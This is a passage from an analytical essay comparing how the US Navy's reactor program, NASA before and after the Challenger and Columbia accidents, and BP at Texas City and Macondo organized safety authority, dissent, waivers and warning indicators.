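At headquarters, the engineer responsible for that component collects comments and writes a reply. Specialists in other sections then review the reply, and each must agree that the change is sound in their own field and suitable overall. The director receives a copy as soon as the engineer writes the reply, and can put it on hold. These copies were still on pink paper in 2003. If the reviewers and the engineer cannot agree, those who object write a formal dissent. The director hears both sides, then decides or orders more analysis.

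Every step is in writing, and in 2003 nobody could approve anything by email. The office was also unusually flat, with 25 section heads reporting directly to the director. About 380 people worked at headquarters, 300 of them engineers. Responsibilities overlapped on purpose. Yang's example is corrosion in reactor valves, for which Rickover held four people responsible: the officer in charge of valves and pipes, the safety engineer, the submarine's project officer and the project officer at the site.

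A minority opinion therefore reaches the decision-maker with its reasoning in writing, but it does not stop the decision. The rule is stricter when a shipyard tests a new reactor plant. A joint group with members from the shipyard, the crew, the design laboratory and Naval Reactors approves the test documents and results, and its decisions must be unanimous. Any member monitoring the plant can halt an operation that looks unsafe.

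People seldom use a right to object if their managers dislike objections, so the office works to make managers welcome them. Rickover wanted his staff to be able to argue forcefully for views they opposed. Admiral Frank Bowman, the director in 2003, told NASA that he was uncomfortable making an important decision if he had heard no disagreement. When everyone agrees, managers have a duty to look for flaws themselves. By 2003, more than 5,000 people in the program had attended a three-hour seminar on the Challenger disaster. The seminar taught managers to seek out minority opinions.

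### Operators, residents and small mistakes

Rickover interviewed every officer who wanted to run a reactor, and his successors have done the same. *Statement of Admiral William Houston* (Houston, 2026) reports that Houston has personally interviewed hundreds of candidates. Crews train for more than a year before they qualify. Most operators must requalify every two years, and a board of experienced officers examines each ship's engineering department annually. The board reports its results to headquarters as well as to the ship's chain of command. Before a new reactor first starts, a headquarters team tests the crew's knowledge, and the director personally authorizes the start.

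Naval Reactors also keeps its own people at the places where others build and repair its reactors. In 2003 it had about 6 to 20 people at each shipyard and about 70 at each laboratory. They watch the work on all three shifts, usually without warning, and can stop an unsafe operation. The senior ones come from headquarters and often return there to fill top jobs, so their careers depend on the director's opinion of them rather than the shipyard's.

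*Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026) adds that the Department of Energy formally assigns the representative at each shipyard, who reports to the director, so the commander of a Navy yard does not supervise the person inspecting the reactor work. Radiation control technicians have both the authority and the duty to stop anyone working in a way that could lead to a mistake.

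The contracts also reduce financial pressure to hurry. In 2003 the main contractors, which ran the laboratories and bought equipment, received their costs plus a fixed fee, with no bonuses, so a laboratory manager earned the company nothing extra by finishing early.

The director learned of problems in several ways. The heads of the field offices and the main contractors spoke privately with the director at least every two weeks, and the field offices also sent letters. Captains of nuclear ships wrote every three months, or monthly when their ships were under repair. A serious problem required a written report straight to the director.

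Staff also report small problems, such as blown fuses and loose wires, because they expect small errors left alone to combine into large ones. After one instructor taught future captains about huge releases of radioactivity, another would talk about quantities a million million million times smaller. The reasoning is that if a captain worries about the tiny leaks, the huge ones will not happen.

### Who is responsible for safety

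Naval Reactors has no separate department responsible for reactor safety. NASA concluded that the office had built safety so thoroughly into ordinary work that "a quality or safety office per se is unnecessary". The engineer who writes a decision and that engineer's section head are fully responsible for its safety, even when someone else reviews it.

Naval Reactors does, however, have a small Reactor Safety and Analysis section. Its head manages no reactor system and so is fairly free from pressure to trade safety for cost. The section analyzes how a reactor would behave in an accident, follows problems at civilian plants, and reviews decisions that affect safety. It has an equal voice with the other sections and no special veto. Like them, it can take a dispute to the director if it loses an argument. Safety committees at the laboratories have even less formal power. They comment on proposals,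 and the laboratory's general manager settles any disagreement.

The case therefore supports a strong central owner with safety built into the work. It gives little support to a separate safety department with a veto, and it does not support leaving safety to whoever builds the product. The shipyards and laboratories do much of the building, but they cannot change the requirements or approve their own exceptions. To a shipyard, Naval Reactors looks like a powerful central authority, but the headquarters engineers who hold that authority also do the technical work. The office's 2003 list of principles, published by the Department of Energy, includes both "centralized technical control of all aspects" and personal responsibility for safety.

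NASA noticed that, on an organization chart, Naval Reactors looked more like the Space Shuttle program, which had just lost Columbia, than like SUBSAFE. At both Naval Reactors and the shuttle program, technical disputes mostly stayed within a single line of command. The important difference was who could settle them. A shuttle program manager could overrule the engineering and safety directors, who then had to appeal elsewhere. A project officer at Naval Reactors needed either the agreement of the technical sections or a ruling from the director, who was an expert and would still be answerable for that reactor years later.

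The NASA team also explained that an office gives up some independence when it builds safety into the work, though more independent reviewers tend to know less about the particular system they review. SUBSAFE's auditors report outside the program they check, whereas the head of reactor safety at Naval Reactors reports to the same director as everyone else. Naval Reactors therefore gets well-informed criticism, but all of it comes from people who work for the director.

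### More than seven thousand reactor-years

The program has never had a reactor accident. By 2003, its reactors had operated for a combined 5,400 years. War on the Rocks' *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?*, which proposes a similar office for naval AI, gives a later figure of more than 6,200 years. The Navy has had roughly 100 reactors in service since 2003, so the total had probably reached about 7,600 years by the end of 2025. Its nuclear ships have traveled more than 179 million miles, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026).

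This is an excellent record, but it is too short to rule out rare accidents. If accidents occur at random and at a constant rate, 7,600 accident-free reactor-years show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one per 2,500 reactor-years. With 100 reactors running, a rate just below that would still mean an accident roughly every 25 years.

The radiation figures are more informative because exposure happens every day. Mueller, Caskey and Bradford report that nobody in the program has received more than 2 rem of radiation in any year since 1979, compared with a federal limit of 5. The workforce's total exposure in 2025 was about 2% of its 1966 peak, even though the Navy had more nuclear ships than in 1966.

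War on the Rocks also credits the program with operating "without a single radiological incident", which is wrong by the program's own definition of "incident". Its staff use the word for fairly minor errors and have repeatedly widened the definition to include smaller ones. The program has, however, never had a radiation exposure of 10 rem or more, the level at which the Department of Energy would have to appoint an accident investigation board.

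Naval Reactors' safety record is partly due to the design of the reactors. NASA pointed out that naval reactors have large safety margins and give operators a long time to respond, so a failure is unlikely to cause major damage quickly. The space shuttle was far less tolerant of failures. But Naval Reactors chose those designs, and an office under more pressure to save weight or money might have chosen others.

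A count of reactor accidents also leaves out some ways a reactor can endanger a ship. A reactor shutdown is not a reactor accident, but in the Navy's reconstruction of the loss of Thresher, a shutdown left the crew without the propulsion they needed to reach the surface.

### USS Hampton and the Charleston exams

In 2007 the Navy found that sailors on the submarine USS Hampton had skipped required checks of the reactor's water chemistry and falsified the records to hide it. The checks help prevent corrosion. The Navy said the reactor was undamaged, but it removed the captain and punished several members of the crew.

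A larger deception came to light in 2014 at the program's training site in Charleston, South Carolina, where sailors had been sharing answers to the exams that qualified them as instructors on a training reactor. Investigators concluded that the cheating had gone on for at least seven years, and the Navy moved to expel at least 34 people.

Charleston is the more troubling case because the program relies heavily on training and testing its operators. The program had resident inspectors, regular audits and a direct reporting line to an admiral throughout those seven years, but none of them exposed the cheating. A sailor exposed it after colleagues offered the answers. As with the falsified steel tests at Bradken, the records alone showed no sign of a problem. Neither episode hurt anyone or damaged a reactor, which suggests that the other layers of protection had some margin. It also means that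 the accident record could stay perfect while standards slipped.

### What outsiders can see and what it costs

Most of the office's technical requirements are secret, so outsiders can check relatively little. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, and its expert advisory committee review new naval designs. NASA described these reviews as the only independent outside assessment of the Navy's reactor safety. In the early 1990s, Congress's auditors, now the Government Accountability Office, spent 14 months examining the program's laboratories and sites, with full access to people and records. They found no significant deficiencies. This is the best outside evidence in the program's favor, but it is more than 30 years old.

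Other praise is less independent than it looks. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the federal board overseeing safety at other defense nuclear sites, commended the program's commitment to protecting the public (DNFSB, 2003), but it based that conclusion on Naval Reactors' own reports and NASA's two volumes.

The office that controls radiation exposure also decides how to present the claims about it, which matters in a dispute over veterans' health. The Department of Veterans Affairs and the Labor Department had granted 73 claims for radiation injury linked to the program, and the Navy considers all of them unjustified. The veterans' department granted another 128 in 2025 alone. Mueller and colleagues disclose that number in a footnote, but since 2023 they have left new veterans' claims out of their main table because they think the awards lack scientific support. They may well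 be right, since most of the doses were very low and the department considers other factors in making awards.

The arrangement is expensive. The office asked for $2.12 billion for fiscal 2025, according to Houston (2024), though this pays for research, new reactors and buildings as well as oversight. Because the office is responsible for reactors until disposal, it must also pay for cleanup, which Houston put at about $7 billion in 2026. The Government Accountability Office found that the program could save billions of dollars and 15 years by working with the Energy Department's cleanup office, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Naval reactor office could save billions partnering with EM, but risk involved* (2026). Sole responsibility therefore seems to have made cleanup slower and more expensive.

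### The case against Rickover's methods

Rickover's critics object to the same concentration of power that made his refusals hard to overrule. For more than three decades, he interviewed the people who might later contradict him, read their drafts and settled their arguments. Staff in such an office may be free to argue about technical details while nobody is in a position to tell the director to stop.

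Critics could point to the 1981 sea trials of USS La Jolla, when the submarine briefly lost control of its depth during a test that Rickover, then 81, was directing. The Navy blamed his handling of the test. Critics could also point to the tens of thousands of dollars' worth of gifts he accepted from General Dynamics, a submarine builder he had overseen. Navy Secretary John Lehman, who had pushed him into retirement, censured him for this in 1985. Rickover denied that the gifts had influenced him. A separate office with authority over the director might have caught either problem sooner.

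Critics also objected to his manner. He bullied suppliers and humiliated candidates in interviews, and critics thought fear was a poor basis for honest reporting. When a program counts every departure from procedure as a deficiency, a tired sailor may be tempted to falsify the log rather than report a lapse. The Hampton and Charleston cases fit this argument, but they happened at least 25 years after he left, and people also cheat in much gentler organizations.

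Rickover's defenders have good evidence that the program did not depend entirely on him. Seven directors have followed him, and the program has accumulated well over half of its reactor-years since 1982, still without a reactor accident. The written procedures, the training and the law evidently outlasted him, but the program still depends on whoever holds the post. A careless director would have the same rank, eight-year term and power over careers as a careful one. An engineer who thought that director was about to start an unsafe reactor could write a dissent, but the director would rule on it.

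## NASA before and after the Challenger and Columbia accidents

NASA, the US space agency, lost the space shuttles Challenger in January 1986 and Columbia in February 2003, each with seven astronauts aboard. It had safety offices before both accidents, but they depended on the people whose work they were supposed to check. After the second accident, NASA set up an independent authority like the Navy's, but soon redesigned it.

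### The silent safety program

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Rubber O-rings should have sealed the joint. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, heard many hours of testimony before it realized that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the telephone conference about the seals the night before launch, and the team that made key decisions during the countdown didn't include one.

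The reporting lines explain much of this silence. At the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, the head of reliability and quality assurance worked for the director who oversaw the hardware's development. At the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, most safety groups answered to the supervisors who prepared the shuttles for flight. NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety overall but had a staff of only 20. One of them spent 25% of the working week on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent 10%.

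The safety staff missed a trend in their own data. Engineers found only one damaged or leaking O-ring in this type of joint during the first nine shuttle flights, but such problems on more than half of the next sixteen. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's quality director, told the commission that the pattern "just jumps off the page" once someone assembles the data. A likely cause was that technicians had begun running a leak test at higher pressure, which blew holes in the putty protecting the rings. In 1985, the booster project told the head of space flight at headquarters that raising the test pressure would reduce the damage.

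Safety officials also gave up some of their own access to information. In 1983 the safety director at the Johnson Space Center in Houston, where the shuttle's program manager worked, submitted a change to the reporting rules so that Marshall no longer had to tell the program manager about most flight safety problems. The director later explained that the old rules had seemed unproductive for a shuttle in regular operation.

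The wrong people also had the power to grant waivers. According to the Rogers Commission, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint after a seal failed on a 1985 flight, then waived it for six flights in a row. A launch constraint meant that a problem was serious enough to justify not launching. The program manager and the head of space flight did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Mulloy could therefore excuse a safety problem in hardware he had to deliver on time.

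### The night before Challenger's launch

On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, learned that the temperature at the launch pad might fall to 18°F overnight. The earlier flight with the coldest O-rings, at about 53°F, had also leaked the most soot past its seals. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, feared that cold rings would be too stiff to seal the joint in time. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, told NASA that the company recommended against launching below 53°F.

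George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy challenged the engineers' reasoning. Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and Thiokol recommended launching.

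Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to prove to Marshall that its boosters were ready. That night, he said, his team had tried to prove that the boosters would fail, and could not. The evidence was uncertain. Boisjoly had admitted on the call that he could not quantify his concern, and gas had also leaked past a seal on a 75°F flight. If Thiokol had needed to show that the joint was safe in the cold, this uncertainty would have been a reason to delay the launch.

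Hardy's promise not to overrule the contractor gave Thiokol a veto in practice, but Thiokol's managers could withdraw that veto, and they were selling boosters to the customer who had just objected. Stanley Reinartz, the shuttle projects manager at Marshall, decided not to take the dispute to the program manager in Houston, so NASA's senior managers never had the chance to decide it. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts, though it was judging in hindsight.

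A safety representative from Marshall might not have changed the outcome. Marshall's safety staff worked for the science and engineering directorate, so a representative who sided with Thiokol's engineers would have had to oppose Hardy, the directorate's second-in-command.

### New offices, old funding

The commission recommended a headquarters safety office with its own workforce, no ties to the programs, and direct authority over safety throughout NASA. NASA created the office in July 1986. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the head of the office never received that authority, and the safety offices at NASA's centers still got most of their money from the programs they oversaw. Congress's auditors recommended central funding for the safety offices in 1990, but NASA still had not adopted it when Columbia was lost.

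Other changes made independent checking harder. In 1996 NASA began transferring most shuttle operations to a single contractor, United Space Alliance. NASA dropped tens of thousands of required government inspections and lost experienced engineers. That year the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress had created after a 1967 fire killed three Apollo astronauts, concluded that the changes had not created unacceptable risks. In 1999, after several close calls, another review team found that NASA's safety organization was not independent enough. A 2002 task force proposed requiring three "keys" to approve a launch, one each for NASA, the contractor and an independent safety group.

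By 2003, the shuttle program was buying safety services from the centers, in amounts that depended partly on its budget. The program manager had a safety staff of one. At Johnson Space Center, a single division chief represented the center, the shuttle program and headquarters at important points in the safety process. The chief also organized a prelaunch safety review for headquarters, which meant assessing the division's own work.

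On paper, the headquarters safety office had considerable power beyond giving advice, because it signed the certificate that a shuttle was ready to fly. But it could not do its own detailed analysis. The Board wrote that safety staff had to choose between rubber-stamping the program's decisions and arguing in committee with people who nearly always had more information. Waivers had meanwhile become routine. NASA listed 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and about three-quarters of them had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed for at least ten years.

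### The requests for pictures of Columbia's wing

About 82 seconds after Columbia lifted off on January 16, 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Foam had struck shuttles many times before, and managers had come to regard these strikes as a maintenance problem. Engineers found the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the impact.

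The US military could photograph spacecraft in orbit. NASA had long had formal procedures for requesting such pictures but had rarely used them, according to a NASA case study (2011). The Columbia Accident Investigation Board identified three separate requests for pictures. Bob Page, who led the group reviewing the launch film, asked a shuttle manager at Kennedy. A manager at United Space Alliance, acting on his engineers' concerns, asked the head of shuttle systems integration at Johnson. Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers analyzing the strike, sent the team's request through Johnson's engineering department, writing, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

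On January 22, the military began preparing to take the pictures. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked several senior colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for them. They said no, but she did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. NASA canceled the request within 90 minutes of making it. According to notes from that day, Ham said nothing could be done even if the pictures showed damage. She was also helping to prepare the next shuttle launch, which NASA would have had to delay if it judged the foam a serious problem.

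The Debris Assessment Team took the cancellation as a refusal. Its other co-chair had learned that managers would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". The team therefore had to show that the wing might be dangerously damaged before it could get the pictures that could have revealed the damage. Like Thiokol's engineers 17 years earlier, its members had to prove danger before anyone would act on their uncertainty.

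Safety officials had a chance to intervene. A manager in the headquarters safety office raised the possibility of military pictures of the shuttle with Bryan O'Connor, NASA's highest-ranking safety official, who left the matter to the shuttle's managers. At the readiness review for the previous flight, after foam had damaged part of a booster, O'Connor had asked for an assessment of the hazard, but that flight went ahead. During Columbia's mission, the safety staff on the Debris Assessment Team and the mission's management team said little.

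Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on February 1. Good pictures could have revealed the damage, though they would not have guaranteed a rescue. In its first briefings to the Board, NASA described a safety program in which any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem, but engineers who only wanted more information could not get it.

The Columbia accident does not support every kind of centralization. The shuttle program already had a strong center, and Ham's team used its central position to end a request for pictures that had come from several places at once. No second authority could order them without the program's consent. In *History As Cause*, its chapter comparing the two accidents, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board held individuals accountable but warned that retirements, resignations and transfers alone could not solve NASA's problems.

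### What NASA learned from the Navy

NASA had begun studying a different safety arrangement before Columbia's final flight. In August 2002 it started the NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange, in which safety staff from the two organizations visited each other's sites and compared their methods. NASA published the interim findings on December 20 (NASA, 2002), 27 days before Columbia's final launch.

The main difference was that a separate technical authority owned the requirements in the Navy's submarine program, while a NASA program manager had full authority over engineering and technical requirements and could adapt NASA's general policies to suit the program. The Navy also rarely granted waivers for new submarines. The NASA team noted that the shuttle program accepted waivers, but thought the program controlled them in a similar way to the Navy. Eight months later, the Board judged that NASA's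 requirements were easier to waive than the Navy's.

The Navy's submarine safety office was clearly responsible for checking compliance. NASA's safety staff advised programs, worked directly on them and were supposed to check them independently, and these roles sometimes conflicted. Navy auditors traced critical parts through their records before certifying a submarine, but NASA did not routinely do this before a shuttle launch. The Navy taught its staff about the Challenger accident, which NASA had not yet included in its own formal safety training.

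The NASA team warned that submarines and spacecraft differed in ways that could limit the comparison. They rely to different degrees on proven designs, face different limits on weight and volume, and offer their crews different chances to recover from a failure. A submarine in trouble can often surface, but a shuttle climbing to orbit had few ways to turn back. The organizations also had different cultures. Thousands of Navy people had gone to sea in nuclear submarines, and senior managers, designers and shipyard workers often rode along on sea trials. Very few NASA employees had flown in space, so fewer had risked their own lives on the work.

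The study has limits as evidence. The NASA team spent its first months mostly studying the Navy and did not formally and directly compare the Navy's processes with NASA's own. Its Navy hosts checked the text for accuracy and suggested some of the wording. The team described how the Navy's system worked but did not measure how much it contributed to the Navy's safety record.

The Board's third example was the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks rockets for the US Air Force and confirms in writing that each one is ready to launch. The Board reported that 2.9% of launches with this review failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches. These figures came from an Aerospace Corporation briefing, and the Board did not adjust them for differences in the rockets, their budgets or their payloads.

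### The independent authority that the Board wanted

The Board considered asking NASA to improve its policies and procedures, or to ground the shuttle altogether. It decided that changing who controlled the shuttle's technology had the best chance of managing the risk. Its main organizational recommendation was an independent Technical Engineering Authority with these powers:

- set and maintain the technical standards for the whole shuttle program
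- grant all waivers to those standards, with nobody else allowed to do so
- decide which events count as anomalies
- analyze trends and hazards across the whole shuttle, and run the systems for reporting them
- verify for itself that each shuttle was ready to launch

The authority would be funded directly by headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The Board separately recommended that the headquarters safety office have its own funding and direct control over the shuttle's entire safety organization. Board member Stephen Turcotte gave the reason, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

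These powers correspond to failures in both accidents. Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint if another body had controlled waivers. An authority that tracked trends and decided what counted as an anomaly might have stopped both the O-ring damage and the foam strikes from being treated as routine. The Board also wanted an independent function that could intervene after launch, which might have overturned the decision not to photograph Columbia.

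The Board's own analysis gives reasons for caution about a new safety body. The Board wrote that an organization's culture can survive a reorganization, and that extra layers of protection make a system more complex and can cause new failures. NASA had also reorganized safety after Challenger without giving the new office the authority or money it needed. A new body would depend on NASA for both.

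### Warrant holders and a simulated collapse

NASA responded with the Independent Technical Authority, which was operating in the chief engineer's office by 2005. Its senior experts, called technical warrant holders, made technical decisions and had budgets and managers separate from those of the programs. They relied on "trusted agents", engineers who did some work for a warrant holder while also working on a project.

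*Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) examined how this arrangement might fail. Leveson, who also studied SUBSAFE, had worked with NASA for years. The researchers first listed about 250 risks to the new authority. For example, it might approve something unsafe, block so many safe decisions that it lost support, decide too slowly, or make good decisions that nobody followed.

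They then built a computer model with nine connected parts, including launch rate, safety budgets, staff skills, the shuttle's age and the authority itself. This method, called system dynamics, calculates how changes in one part affect the others over time and how those effects feed back on the first. For instance, if a run of successful launches makes managers complacent, they may cut safety work. Risk then rises unnoticed, because accidents usually take years to happen.

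The researchers ran the model 200 times, randomly varying the settings for the authority by up to 30% in either direction. In more than 75% of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time. Even then, its effectiveness slowly declined as people came to see safety as a solved problem and moved resources elsewhere.

In the other runs, the authority gained influence quickly and then lost nearly all of it. This happened when it had some combination of too few resources, too little support and too few staff. Accidents in the model then made managers spend more on safety, but by then the warrant holders had lost too much credibility to use the money well. They and the safety staff were overwhelmed by problems and granted many waivers so that the shuttle could keep flying.

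A heavier workload could start the decline. When incidents increased, the authority at first investigated them faster. As the backlog grew, its people worked less carefully, so their fixes were less effective and more incidents followed. The researchers suggested sharing technical decisions among more people to relieve this bottleneck. They also worried that the trusted agents faced the project pressures that the warrant holders had escaped. The warrant holders relied on information from engineers outside the authority, which made them less independent in practice than on paper.

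The researchers also used the model to identify warning signs. A buildup of waivers was a poor early warning because it became noticeable only when risk was already rising fast. The number of incidents under investigation changed sooner. The researchers thought one of the best signs would be whether the authority could keep recruiting NASA's most respected engineers, since employees know which jobs carry prestige.

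The 75% figure is the share of simulated settings in which the authority succeeded, not a forecast of the real authority's chance of success. The runs covered about 1,000 months, or 83 years, while the shuttle flew for 30. In an earlier version of the model, the researchers represented the authority by assuming better reporting, better reviews and more power for safety decision-makers, so the drop in risk is unsurprising. NASA's authority program also paid for part of the research. The study is more useful for explaining how an independent body can keep its formal powers while losing the staff, information and respect it needs to use them.

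### Technical authority moves to the centers

NASA soon dropped the warrant system. Under Michael Griffin, who became administrator in April 2005, it moved technical authority into the management of its centers. Headquarters now delegates this authority through the center directors to people responsible for engineering, safety and crew health, some of whom are assigned to particular programs. Griffin wanted clearer responsibilities, with programs answerable for cost and schedule and centers for technical quality. The centers also employed most of the experts already.

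The resulting structure resembles a matrix arrangement. It addresses the researchers' concern about a bottleneck by spreading decisions among more people, but it also brings back part of an older risk, because the centers depend on large programs for much of their work and a center director may hesitate to obstruct one.

Boeing's Starliner capsule tested the arrangement in 2024. It carried two NASA astronauts to the International Space Station that June, but it leaked helium and several of its thrusters failed on the way. Boeing was confident it could bring the crew home safely. NASA could not predict the thrusters' behavior well enough to agree, and in August it decided to bring the capsule back empty. Officials said the NASA organizations at the final review were unanimous. Starliner landed safely in September, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

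This time, NASA treated uncertainty about the hardware as a reason not to use it, which it had not done on the night before Challenger's launch. The capsule's safe landing does not show that NASA was wrong, since a risk can be too high for a crew even if the vehicle will probably survive. But refusing was easier than in 1986 or 2003, because the astronauts could wait on the station for another spacecraft.

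NASA approved Starliner's crewed flight without fully understanding why thrusters had failed on its earlier uncrewed flights. Thrusters failed again on the crewed flight, and in February 2026 NASA classified it as a Type A mishap, the agency's most serious category. NASA administrator Jared Isaacman said the most troubling failures were in decision-making and leadership, not hardware.

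## BP: safety left to business units, then taken back to the center

BP, the British oil company, acquired a central safety organization in 1999 and broke it up. It gave most of the work to plant managers, who also had to meet profit and cost targets. An explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, and a blowout killed 11 on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010. BP then created a new central safety function and placed its staff inside the company's operations.

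### Refineries run as separate businesses

BP inherited the central organization from Amoco, an American company it merged with. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the organization included a process safety group that reported to a senior vice president and wrote standards for the refineries. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases, rather than falls and other accidents that usually hurt one worker at a time. BP saved money by spreading this work across the company. Voluntary committees replaced the formal group, and the refineries kept using Amoco's engineering specifications although nobody updated them.

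Each refinery was typically a business unit, run by a business unit leader with a performance contract. Financial results and cost reduction counted most in these contracts. Health, safety and environmental measures together usually counted for less than 20%. The safety measures covered deaths, injuries and vehicle accidents, but not process safety. In the bonus plan at Texas City, cost categories counted for 50% and safety for 10%.

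Safety authority at Texas City was mostly embedded. The refinery's process safety group had a manager and four coordinators, who oversaw the review of 1,500 to 2,000 changes to the plant each year. They tracked equipment inspections and unfinished safety work, but these figures did not affect the plant's contract. The Baker Panel, chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker, found that BP had no high-ranking process safety leader dedicated to refining (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

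Engineers Ireland's *Texas City refinery explosion* points out that BP centralized control of financial performance but not the management of process safety risk. In 1999 its chief executive set a target of cutting business units' cash costs by at least 25% within about two years. One refinery's leader thought this was unsafe and refused to make the full cut. Texas City cut its fixed costs by 23% in a single year. Local authority could protect a refinery from a bad order only if its leader was willing to refuse it.

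### How the tower overflowed

On March 23, 2005, operators at Texas City were restarting a unit that made ingredients for gasoline. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The level gauge covered only part of the bottom nine feet and wrongly showed the level falling, and a separate alarm failed to sound.

Liquid spilled over into a pipe at the top, and the rising pressure opened three relief valves. These emptied into a blowdown drum, a vessel for catching emergency releases, which had a stack open to the air. The drum overfilled, and liquid shot out of the stack and formed a vapor cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All 15 people killed were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum. Another 180 people were injured.

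Several checks should have interrupted this sequence. Refinery policy required senior managers to confirm before a startup that everyone who wasn't needed had left the area, but nobody did this. Managers also knew that the gauge and two other pieces of equipment were faulty. A missing record is enough to hold up a Navy submarine's certification, but at Texas City people ticked off steps that nobody had done, and no independent office stopped the startup.

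The refinery had also passed up chances to replace the open stack with a flare, which burns escaping vapor. In 2002, engineers designing a flare line for a neighboring unit asked whether to make it large enough to serve this one too. The refinery manager chose a smaller line, which would save $150,000, and told staff to "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases."

### Who received the warnings

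BP's executives in London had known since 2002 that the refinery was in poor condition. That year a new site director ordered a study, which found serious concern about a major accident after more than 80 leaks of flammable material in two years. A follow-up attributed the problems to a decade of reduced maintenance spending. BP spent more afterward, but mostly on docks, storage tanks and utilities rather than the units that processed oil.

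In August 2004 the process safety manager at BP's Texas City refinery told plant managers that the site accounted for over 90% of BP's refining losses from process safety accidents so far that year. The next month, a presentation to BP's refining leaders put the site in the high-risk category. Consultants then surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. They reported in January 2005 that workers had an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Refinery managers showed the main findings to two senior refining executives in February.

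Meanwhile, those executives' part of the company had ordered another 25% budget cut. The refinery's business unit leader argued that the cut was too deep and got back less than half of the money. On February 20 the refinery's health and safety manager wrote of being "on the verge of something bigger happening". A safety plan dated eight days before the explosion warned that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months.

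The process safety manager could describe the danger but did not control the money for repairs. The business unit leader had commissioned the survey and ran the refinery, but was also accountable for its profits, which exceeded $1 billion in 2004. Only executives above the business unit leader could relax the cost targets.

Safety reports lost detail before they reached those executives. Refinery leaders were supposed to report on safety to BP's chief executive each year, but their reports went instead to the refining vice president's staff, who combined them. In 2004 the combined report described "real advancements" and omitted three major accidents at Texas City that had killed three workers.

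Poor reporting is only part of the explanation. The senior executive team had seen photographs of the dead workers at a meeting that October. Carolyn Merritt, then chair of the Chemical Safety Board, said in 2007 that executives and the board of directors "either did not get, or failed to respond to" information about process safety (Claims Journal, 2007). A separate reporting line for safety staff can help information reach executives, but it does much less when they have the information and do not act on it.

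### Why low injury rates hid the danger

The recordable injury rate available to BP's executives seemed to show that the Texas City refinery was improving. This rate counts injuries and work-related illnesses per 100 full-time workers in a year. Before the explosion, it was a third of the industry average, and in July 2004 the refinery reported its lowest rate ever.

Workers fall, cut themselves and crash vehicles often enough that this injury rate falls when they become more careful. Refineries explode so rarely that the rate contains almost no information about the risk of an explosion. BP's version also counted a death the same as an injury, so three deaths in a workforce of 2,000 would raise the rate by only 0.15.

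Other figures were better indicators of the danger. Between 2002 and 2004, leaks and similar releases at Texas City rose from 399 a year to 607. The share of process safety tasks that staff completed on time fell from 95% to 79%. The process safety manager said this share had been falling since 2003, when BP stopped using it to calculate bonuses.

Executives watched the injury rate instead. BP's vice president for health and safety in refining told investigators that company leaders had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injuries were declining. Weeks before the explosion, a senior executive raised the site's bonus scores.

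British regulators had already criticized BP's decentralized management after three accidents at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, saying it stood in the way of a consistent strategy against major accidents. Three BP engineers, one of them the process safety manager at Texas City, published the lessons in 2004, including the warning that days lost to injury are a poor guide to process safety.

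The Baker Panel examined all five of BP's American refineries and found that the company had made the same mistake with injury rates at each. Its members included Nancy Leveson, who has studied both SUBSAFE and NASA, and Admiral Frank Bowman, a former director of Naval Reactors. The Chemical Safety Board modeled its investigation on the Columbia inquiry. These reports share people and ideas with the earlier cases, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than if they had started independently. The figures on leaks, budgets and bonuses do not depend on those ideas.

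### The engineers at the Macondo well

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon was finishing BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. BP designed the well and made the main decisions about it, though it did not own the rig. Monteiro and colleagues, who include the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, summarize his finding that BP's engineers answered to the managers of its regional businesses. If an engineer proposed a safer but slower method, the engineer's own manager immediately weighed it against cost and production, without a senior technical expert having to consider it first. The few experts at headquarters issued guidelines but did not check whether anyone followed them.

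The presidential commission on the oil spill found that BP had a formal process for reviewing changes to a well's design, but usually didn't apply one to changes in drilling procedures in the last weeks and days. The Macondo team made several of these procedural changes itself, without a formal risk analysis or a review by experts outside the team.

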